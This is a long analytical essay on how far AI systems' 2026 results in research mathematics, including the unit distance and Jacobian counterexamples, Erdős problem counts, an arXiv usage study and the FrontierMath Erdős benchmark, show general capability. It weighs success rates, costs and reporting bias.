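The points in the plane come from all the numbers in the system, with a fixed denominator allowed, whose coordinates all have length at most R. (The full proof may shift the whole collection slightly.) Each number's first coordinate is its point. In these systems, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a number x whose coordinates all have length at most R − 1 therefore gives a sum within the limit, and the points for x and the sum are one unit apart.

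The collection has at most B^f points and at least ½A^f pairs at unit distance, where A and B don't depend on f. If A is larger than B, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to the power log A / log B, which is greater than 1 and stays fixed as f grows. If A were 110 and B were 100, for instance, there would be about n^1.02 pairs. In the simplified proof,

A/B = π(k + 1) / (18r³)

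so one only has to choose a large enough k.

This works only if r stays fixed while f grows without limit. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 guarantees infinite sequences of such number systems, and one can choose them so that 101 splits at every stage. The simplified proof has r = 510,510 and gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with this larger δ, n^δ reaches 10 only when n has about 72 digits, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

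#### What the specialists thought of it

Most of the ideas were old. Number theorists had used a similar argument about classes, and coding theorists had used infinite sequences of number systems to construct codes. The new step was to use number systems of increasing size in a problem about the plane. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems that varied but stayed within a fixed size. He had thought of letting the size increase but found the idea "very scary", because the calculations are hard to follow and often lead nowhere.

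According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. Litt, one of the outside mathematicians who checked the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

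But Gowers had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer finding by trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom was also less surprised once he knew it was a counterexample, and he saw the construction as a natural but highly non-trivial extension of Erdős's. He thought some geometers would be disappointed that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. However, Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

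### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, but it might still send two distant points to the same place. For example, the exponential function on the complex numbers has a derivative that is never zero, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant never sends two points to the same place.

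Mathematicians had published faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but that the map sends three different points to the same point. The map also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can leave the additional coordinates unchanged.

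Checking a counterexample like this takes only standard algebra, to calculate the determinant and substitute the three points. Liu reports that within a day others had verified this one in Isabelle, a proof language similar to Lean.

It is less clear how much the solution depended on Alpöge. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him, and Roytburg notes that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Neither she nor Liu explains how much mathematical guidance he gave Claude, so we can't tell whether Claude solved the problem autonomously.

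Specialists also had reservations about the counterexample's depth. Mathew said one could check that it was correct, but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it. Tao later published an explanation. According to Liu, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### OpenAI's releases from August to October

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 came from Astra, a model it had not yet released. One showed that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic when Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and the question had stayed open since. Another result disproved Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture from the early 1980s, which says roughly that certain groups can be recovered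 from infinite-dimensional algebras built from them.

All ten results came with Lean certificates, so the formal proofs are almost certainly valid. But some in the field suspect that key ideas came from other researchers' unpublished work. If so, the proofs are much weaker evidence of Astra's capability.

The Navier–Stokes claim followed in September. Mathematicians have asked since at least the 1930s whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's proof constructs such a breakdown when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean certificate has about 230,000 lines, but Liu reports a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Liu also distinguishes the result from the unforced Clay Millennium problem, whereas *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes the forced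 version as a Clay problem.

Sergiu Klainerman, a specialist in equations of this type, calls the result technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids, because the solutions are extremely complicated, unphysical and probably unstable. People had also laid some of the groundwork. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted related results on the same day, and Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind their approach. Buckmaster and Alpöge followed with the unforced proof in November. It has a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

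OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's group examined 11 manuscripts with Liu's checking software, OSVerify, and found mistakes in all of them, though a mistake does not necessarily invalidate a result. In November, Liu still wrote that many of the main results would be milestones in their areas if correct. One concerns Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space, which contain a line segment pointing in every direction. Another is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. For the zeta function, this weaker form follows from the November proof of the full hypothesis, whether or not OpenAI's argument is sound.

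Klainerman reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described his area of research as "annihilated" by the release. This suggests that at least some of the results were not trivial, but it is one specialist's view of one area, and the manuscripts cover many.

### The route to the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also began with an older technique. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for a simpler mathematical system that resembles the whole numbers. His proof uses a method from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that he found a substitute for this method, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

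The collaboration took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. After the official certification, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

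### Recombination and new theory

Many of these solutions combine methods already in the literature. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying that the model behind the unit distance result "did not invent something fundamentally new". Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* likewise describes the result as impressive but not a radical break from AI's earlier progress.

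Klainerman thinks this limits what the solutions can show. In an established field, other people have already formulated the questions and developed the concepts and methods, so a system that is good at searching and combining has what it needs. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. His example is the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then related the question to the symmetries of the equation's solutions, and his framework transformed algebra. An AI system that could produce a proof like Abel's might still be unable to invent a framework like Galois's.

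Hardly any mathematicians can do what Galois did either. Most research applies known methods to new questions, sometimes with a clever twist, and referees don't reject a paper because its tools are old. Litt compares the unit distance proof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which are both well known, fairly short and clever. The number theorist Arul Shankar, another of the nine, calls the unit distance proof very "human" and considers it evidence that AI models can have original ideas.

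Gowers suggests a way to make the disagreement more precise. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because somebody without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, which a patient machine could try. Forty bits mean about a trillion. On this measure, cheap computing can replace a little insight but not a lot, unless the machine also gets better at choosing what to try.

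The hints for the unit distance proof might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to let the number system grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers thinks these hints are fairly short in total, even with extra weight for surprising ones. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, about the number of distinct distances between points, would need much longer hints. He says he is speculating wildly, and adds that proofs that need long hints are very hard for people to find too. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

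This reply rebuts the claim that recombination isn't real research. If a journal would accept the unit distance proof from a person, a machine's use of known tools is no reason to value it less. But the reply doesn't show that AI systems can build theories. The solutions don't show that they can't, either, because only the answer counts in solving an open problem. A system that could invent a theory wouldn't need to if existing methods were enough.

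There is some more direct evidence about other parts of research. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions, and that their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. This matters because, as Lehalle (2026) points out in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, most mathematics papers don't settle a question that everyone already considers important. The author has to choose a problem and persuade others that it is worth solving. Lehalle also objects that machine-checked proofs convey neither a purpose nor a readable line of reasoning. That is a good reason for mathematicians to want more than a Lean file, but it is weaker evidence about the solver's ability, because an unreadable proof may be just as hard to find as a readable one.

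The Riemann proof is the most interesting case for this dispute. If the substitute for Stepanov's method turns out to be a new concept with wide uses, at least one AI-assisted solution will have gone beyond recombining known ideas. But Alpöge says he found the substitute himself, so that wouldn't show that Claude can invent concepts.

Skill at recombination may matter more than theory-building to the question of general capability. Many sciences have large literatures whose specialists rarely read each other's work, and a system that connects their findings could be very useful. However, a system can often rule out a promising combination in mathematics by reasoning alone, whereas in medicine somebody may have to run a trial.

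### What a single case proves

A checked solution shows that an AI system can produce a result of this kind, given the help and computing power it had. This conclusion is modest, but it refutes claims that AI can never do such a thing. Bubeck told Castelvecchi that a year earlier, people had thought language models might be fundamentally unable to go beyond their training data. The unit distance proof makes that view very hard to maintain, at least if "going beyond" includes proving things that nobody had proved.

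Claims about what AI can't do have also become outdated quickly, so an unsolved problem is poor evidence of a permanent limit on AI. In May, Castelvecchi reported that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. In July, Buzzard said that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript on a question about six-dimensional spheres that Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. Claude had produced the manuscript under Alpöge's direction. According to Liu, experts considered its construction plausible but were still examining it in November.

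A single case doesn't show how often the system succeeds or what a success costs. The table below lists what the solvers or commentators have disclosed. A dash means the accounts by Castelvecchi, Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Roytburg, Liu, Klainerman and Techno-Science give no figure.

| Result | Attempts or effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | – | – |
| Unit distance conjecture | One of a collection of Erdős problems | – |
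| Jacobian conjecture | – | – |
| Ten results of August | – | – |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | As many as 10,000 agents | Many millions of dollars, as Klainerman heard |
| 722 manuscripts | About 4,000 problems | – |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks with Alpöge | – |

Only the October release comes with even a rough count of attempts. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times that AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. This is reporting bias, and solving a more famous problem doesn't remove it. Repeating the result helps more. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If so, OpenAI's result was probably not an extremely rare accident.

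One case also doesn't establish which abilities the solution required. Bloom lists four things a person would have needed to find the unit distance counterexample: serious time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems and knowledge of the relevant theory. A machine trained on a wide range of mathematics that can spend long periods on approaches likely to fail has an advantage on all four. Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one. On her view, the problem stayed open more because nobody had a reason to assemble them than because they lacked the ability.

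### When the solver is a general-purpose model

EQP could not attempt other kinds of work, so its success was no evidence of general capability, but a language model's success may be some evidence because language models can attempt such work.

The unit distance result is the best single case for this inference. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, and that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, aim it at this problem, or give it special software for searching through proof strategies. If that is accurate, the model is very unlikely to have only one special trick (hypothesis T). But the proof can't show whether the model is good only at problems with checkable answers (C) or broadly capable (G).

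The description comes from the company itself, and a general-purpose model may still have been trained extensively on mathematics. The other cases are harder to interpret because some of the ability may lie in the surrounding software or in the person directing the work. The forced Navier–Stokes proof needed a large swarm of agents, and a professional mathematician directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

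OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The proof doesn't test this claim, but OpenAI can test it by giving the same model problems from those fields.

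## Counts of solved problems in the Erdős database and on arXiv

A single AI solution may result from luck or undisclosed help, but those explanations become much less plausible when many people report solutions from different models. A long list of solutions can also show which kinds of problems AI systems solve and whether the pace is changing. Two large public counts are a register of AI work on the Erdős problems and a study of papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before journals review them.

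Neither count includes the failures. This matters because the number of solutions depends on two things:

solutions = attempts × success rate

If AI systems solve 10 problems in one month and 40 in another, they may have become four times as likely to succeed, or people may have given them four times as many problems. A list of solutions does show that the systems can solve at least the problems on it.

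### The register of AI contributions

Tao set up a community wiki page to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, counted the entries they found there on 4 September. By then the page carried a notice that nobody was updating it any more, and its latest data were from 30 June 2026. Its main categories were these:

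| Category | Distinct problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Human involvement "non-significant", no comparable published result known |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | The same, but a comparable result turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | The same, but a comparable result was known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Human involvement "significant" |
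| Literature search | 77 | AI looked for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | Somebody recorded a formal version of a proof or result |

A problem can appear in several rows, so adding up the rows overstates the number of distinct problems. The largest category is formalization, which usually starts from an existing proof. Collaborations outnumber standalone solutions by about two to one.

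Even the figure of 57 is not a count of problems that AI solved alone. Jiang and colleagues warn that the register mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that many of the AI-generated proofs on Bloom's site are probably correct, but that for a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

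An entry also changes category when somebody finds an earlier paper. The first two rows contain 81 problems, assuming none appears in both, and comparable results had turned up for 24 of them (30 percent) by the end of June. More such papers may exist, and finding them would reduce the remaining 57. In his notes on the wiki, as The Decoder summarised them, Tao also warned that literature searches may be incomplete. He cautioned readers against inferring a success rate from the page, since people rarely report failures.

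### Thirteen answers from 700 problems

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account of its failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). In the first week of December 2025, the company's researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

Aletheia, which checks its own work, marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians set 12 of these aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. The other 13 addressed the problem he intended.

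Only two of those 13 were complete and apparently new solutions, to Problems 652 and 1051, and the solution to Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. In five other cases, Aletheia found a solution that was already in the literature. In three, it worked out a solution itself, but someone had already published it. The remaining three answers solved only part of a problem.

Jiang and colleagues therefore object to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The numerator combines proofs with successful literature searches, and the denominator includes problems that were open only according to the database. The rate varies greatly with what one counts:

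| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Answer to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New solution to all or part of it | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| New and complete solution | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

None of these percentages measures how often Aletheia can produce a correct proof. The mathematicians didn't grade the 488 answers that Aletheia rejected, and some of those may have been right. An unknown number of the 700 problems were also misstated, so no answer to the question as written would have counted.

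The number of new solutions fell as people searched harder for earlier ones. At one stage the researchers believed they had nine, but by the end of January they had five. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so somebody had probably found an earlier solution to one more problem. The researchers spent less effort checking the proofs than searching for earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant, and a formal proof would not have helped with either of those two tasks.

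Feng and colleagues also concluded that the problems were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". They judged that none of the five new solutions would justify a research paper by itself, and that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions. They think it highly plausible that people found the solutions years ago but did not consider them important enough to publish.

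A second DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5 percent), working from statements that people had already written in Lean. The proofs were certainly valid, but the count was too high. *FrontierMath Erdős* traces the nine statements to seven different problems, because some were parts or variants of a problem, and finds that the agent had unambiguously settled four of the seven, or 1.1 percent of the 353.

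### Tao's estimate and what followed

These low rates fit Tao's January 2026 estimate that AI could solve 1 to 2 percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. At the end of that month, 696 problems on Bloom's site were not marked as solved, so his estimate amounts to about 7 to 14 problems. Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own at that time and three that they had partly solved.

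Five months later, the register had 57 problems in its standalone category, or about 8 percent of 696. Even if half of these were wrong or incomplete, the share would be about twice the top of Tao's range. His estimate concerned the tools available in January, so the later count doesn't show that it was mistaken. Better models are the obvious explanation for the increase, but more people were also trying.

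The totals on Bloom's site show a similar increase, but the denominator is hard to pin down because Bloom kept adding problems. On 31 October 2025, according to Bubeck and colleagues, the site listed 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. By August 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were open. The number of solved problems had therefore risen by about 145, while the number of open ones had fallen by only 33, so the drop in open problems greatly understates the progress.

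Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, which gives a rough baseline of five to six a month before the surge. The solved count later rose by about 16 a month. AI isn't responsible for the whole difference, because Bloom added a comment section in August 2025 that brought many new people to the problems, and some of the new entries may have been solved before he listed them. AI tools had also helped move roughly 100 problems into the solved column between October 2025 and early 2026, according to Scientific American, but most of these came from literature searches.

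The register has no successor with the same categories, so the most recent large count is OpenAI's October 2026 release of 372 results from about 4,000 problems. These figures give only a rough success rate because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs. Jiang and colleagues point out that one result may contain a main theorem, its consequences and a second proof of the theorem.

### AI use in 32,944 mathematics papers

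Jin and colleagues studied a much broader range of mathematics than the Erdős problems cover. They collected all 32,944 papers posted to arXiv's mathematics categories between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each one and fill in a questionnaire about how its authors had used AI. The model had to support each judgment with a quotation from the paper.

It found 3,575 papers that disclosed AI use. In 1,712 of them the use was substantive, meaning AI helped construct proofs, formulate problems, formalize or verify results, or helped with the research in some other way. The rest reported only help with language, code, references and the like. Substantive use rose from 1.39 percent of papers in March to 14.09 percent in August.

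The 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 510 (71 percent) as fully resolved. It classed 329 of those as proved and 181 as disproved, so most of the claimed resolutions don't depend on a counterexample. It labelled another 93 records as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

A language model assigned these labels based on the authors' own claims, and nobody checked the mathematics for the study, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. They also had not finished comparing the model's answers with human readings of a sample, so its error rate is unknown.

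Their list of the 50 oldest resolved problems shows some of the ways such a count can go wrong. The first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result from the 1950s, and Erdős Problem 164, which Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022. The papers may have formalized these theorems or found new proofs, but the problems were not open in 2026. Erdős's conjecture about sums and products appears twice because two papers dealt with it, and one entry describes it as disproved without mentioning that the version for whole numbers is still open.

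The 71 percent is also not a success rate, because authors whose attempts with AI fail usually have no paper to post. Even where a paper is correctly labeled as substantive use, the AI may not have solved the problem. A paper gets that label even if AI only formalized its proof, and 487 of the 1,712 papers don't report any AI help with constructing proofs.

Of the 329 records with a known year (by coincidence, the same number as the proved ones), 92 date from before 2000, including 68 from before 1990. The rest, more than 70 percent, are from 2000 or later. Long-standing problems are thus a minority of the dated records, though their share might be different if the undated records were included.

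### Differences between fields of mathematics

The arXiv study is more useful for examining breadth within mathematics because it covers 31 fields. The table shows seven of them. Its last column, calculated from the same data, gives the share of papers that disclosed AI use but no substantive use.

| Field | Papers | Substantive AI use | Other AI use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.11% | 10.5% |
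| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.74% | 8.6% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 7.95% | 4.8% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 6.50% | 3.4% |
| Optimization and control | 2,554 | 2.86% | 5.9% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.21% | 3.3% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.91% | 6.4% |

Substantive use of AI was more than five times as common in combinatorics as in partial differential equations, the study of equations that describe things like heat and fluid flow. With over 3,000 papers in each field, chance can't explain the gap. But the rate was at least 1.8 percent in all 31 fields, so AI had some part in research throughout mathematics.

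It's tempting to conclude that AI systems are simply better at combinatorics. They may be, and Liu thinks that their ability varies across areas. But at least four other explanations fit the same figures:

- *Training data.* Models may have seen more solved problems of the kind that combinatorialists work on.
- *Ease of checking.* An author can often test a combinatorial construction with a short program, whereas a proof about differential equations may need pages of estimates that only a specialist can follow.
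- *Adoption.* The people who took up AI tools first may happen to work in combinatorics, or may have gone there because lists like Bloom's offered them problems. Of the 50 oldest problems in the study's list, 14 are connected with Erdős.
- *Disclosure.* Some fields may expect authors to mention AI, while in others people use it and don't say so.

The last column of the table covers papers whose authors used AI only for language, code or references, where AI's skill at proving theorems shouldn't matter much. These papers were still 2.6 times as common in combinatorics as in differential equations, so a good part of the gap in substantive use may come from different adoption or disclosure habits, or from a greater need for code in combinatorics.

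Differences in access to AI tools and willingness to disclose their use are unlikely to account for all the differences between fields. Numerical analysts reported non-substantive AI use more often than number theorists did, so they clearly had access to the tools and were willing to disclose using them. But they reported substantive use only a quarter as often as number theorists. Perhaps AI is worse at numerical analysis, or perhaps the field involves fewer self-contained theorems for it to prove.

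The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the number of attempts. Combinatorialists would write about 400 papers if they tried AI on 4,000 questions and it helped with 10 percent, or if they tried it on 1,000 and it helped with 40 percent. A difference in ability would also produce a difference in adoption, because people keep using a tool that works for them and drop one that doesn't. Jin and colleagues therefore make no claim about which explanation is right.

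A low share doesn't mark the limit of what AI can do in a field either. The forced Navier–Stokes proof is a result about partial differential equations, though it took thousands of agents. The unevenness is mainly a reason not to treat mathematics as one domain when judging general capability. If differences in ability explain even part of it, a success rate from combinatorics would overstate AI's ability in differential equations, so it wouldn't generalize even within mathematics.

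### What the public evidence leaves out

Tao says the claim that AI can do research mathematics is incomplete unless it specifies which tools can do which tasks in which fields, at what cost, with how much human supervision and at what success rate. People who disagree about the claim have often assumed different details. He thinks most of the public evidence lacks these details, because companies and users announce their successes and frequently leave out the failures, the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature.

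The missing attempts affect the cost per solution as well as the success rate, because that cost includes the money spent on failed attempts. DeepMind put the cost of its May run at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the whole run cost about $106,000, or more than $26,000 for each of the four problems it clearly settled.

Human help is hard to judge even when people disclose it. The register separates "significant" from "non-significant" involvement, but the distinction is a matter of opinion. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the users are often mathematically sophisticated and that the prompts behind many results are unpublished, so the users' insight may have guided the search to an unknown degree.

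Overlap with the literature ranges from repeating a published proof to combining known results in a new way. Aletheia's three rediscoveries fall somewhere in between. The researchers found no sign in the records of its reasoning that it had copied the published solutions, but it could have learned them during training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

Among these omissions, unreported failures and hidden human help make AI systems look more capable than they are. Others can make the counts too low, because some arXiv authors don't mention that they used AI, and some proofs that no expert has had time to check may be correct and new.

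Adamczewski and Bloom also point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Users tend to try the newest model on problems that are still open. When it solves one, an older model might have solved it too if someone had tried it, so the date of a solution doesn't show when AI systems first became able to find it.

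## Controlled tests on fixed sets of research problems

Counts of announced solutions leave out failures. The simplest way to include them is to write down a list of problems before any system tries them, then report every result. This stops a company from quietly dropping the problems its model failed on, and lets readers compare the share of the list that each model solved.

The testers also have to fix the budget, because a success rate depends on how many attempts it allows. A model with a 3 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 26 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The rules on software and human help have to be fixed too, so that readers know how much a mathematician steered the work. These measures fill most of the gaps that Tao found in the public evidence, but they don't prevent contamination, which depends on the choice of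 problems. Some testers therefore use unsolved problems, and others use solved problems whose solutions are unpublished.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The most demanding test on unsolved problems is FrontierMath Erdős, which Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom released on 1 September 2026. Bloom chose the problems that looked most difficult and interesting from the 652 open problems on his site. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that he included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and set no upper limit on difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August.

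The list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the problem appears as three conjectures, one for each value. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom thinks a single insight could conceivably settle all seven, though that would be very surprising.

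Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation, so it can succeed whether the conjecture is true or false. The model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. When it submits a proof, a separate program compiles it in isolation, confirms that the theorem is identical to the trusted statement and replays every step through Lean's kernel. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's workspace, so tampering with its own copy of Lean would not help the model.

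Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 for $218 and proved Problem 126 for $247. Its other attempts used up their budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 did not solve any of the problems.

Epoch AI corrected Astra's score because the software had underestimated the model's costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that cost at most $300, which excluded a third solution, a disproof of Problem 1 that cost $405. The correction is slightly imperfect because the budget display still showed about $140 left when Astra had really spent $300, and Astra might have paced its work differently with a correct display.

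#### What 2 out of 68 supports

Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent. Astra would have had a 2.5 percent chance of solving two or more problems if its true rate were 0.4 percent, and about the same chance of solving two or fewer if it were 10 percent.

This interval applies to other problems like the ones Bloom chose, if his 68 are a fair sample of them. It doesn't apply to unsolved mathematics in general, or even to the rest of the Erdős list. Some of the problems also overlap, such as the seven on Sidon sets, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

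The scores alone don't show that Astra is better than the other models. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from the same model about half the time. With five equally good models, this would happen about 20 percent of the time. A score of zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 5 percent, which is higher than Astra's observed rate.

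#### Repeated attempts

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and varying agent setups. These attempts don't count towards the benchmark score, but they show how Astra's chances differ between problems better than the score does. The table includes the benchmark attempts.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
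| 1 | If all subsets of a set have different sums, its largest number must be large | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph that is very close to two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of n numbers have far more than log n different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
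| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for some two-colourable graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI also completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 other problems. Astra failed in all 172 of these attempts.

The repeated attempts do distinguish Astra from the other four models, at least on Problems 74 and 126. Astra succeeded in all eight of its further attempts at these problems, not counting its two benchmark solutions, which were the reason for looking at them. The other models each tried both problems once and failed every time. If all five models were equally good at these problems, the chance that all eight failures would belong to the other four would be 1 in 12,870. If Astra is compared with only one of them, the chance that both failures would belong to that model is 1 in 45. The changes in Astra's setup weaken the comparison a little, but the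 larger budgets probably don't, because every solution to these two problems cost less than $300.

More attempts also raised the cost per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so these solutions couldn't have been in their training data. For newer models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before their cutoffs and compare the models on the rest.

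### How well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

Bloom thought all 68 conjectures were hard, but they were not equally hard for Astra, which solved Problem 74 in all six attempts. If Astra had the same chance on every problem, its overall record would imply a chance of about 7 percent per attempt, and the probability of six successes in six attempts on Problem 74 would be less than one in five million. Its average chance on the 56 problems it did not solve was probably below about 2 percent per attempt. Astra may still be able to solve a few of the 56, since it would fail all three attempts about 30 percent of the time on a problem that it solves one time in three.

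Astra therefore had an excellent chance of solving two problems, a moderate chance of solving three and very little chance of solving most of the others. Its average of 3 percent is a poor guide to whether it will solve a particular conjecture.

#### The oldest problem

Problem 1 is the clearest case in which age was misleading. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two subsets have the same sum. For a set of n numbers, the powers of 2 give a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Some sets do slightly better, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, however small a fraction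 one chooses, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

Astra solved five of the 65 problems, including the oldest, which had been open for 95 years. If a problem's age were unrelated to how hard it is for machines, the oldest would have had about an 8 percent chance of being among the five. One problem is too little evidence to show whether age and difficulty are related.

Mathematicians may have spent some of their effort trying to prove the wrong answer. Erdős believed the conjecture in Problem 1 was true. For Problem 74, he and his co-authors András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that a suitable graph existed. Astra proved instead that three colours are always enough if a graph is close enough to two-colourable. In both cases, years of trying to prove the expected answer would be weak evidence of how hard it was to prove the opposite.

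#### Short proofs that people missed

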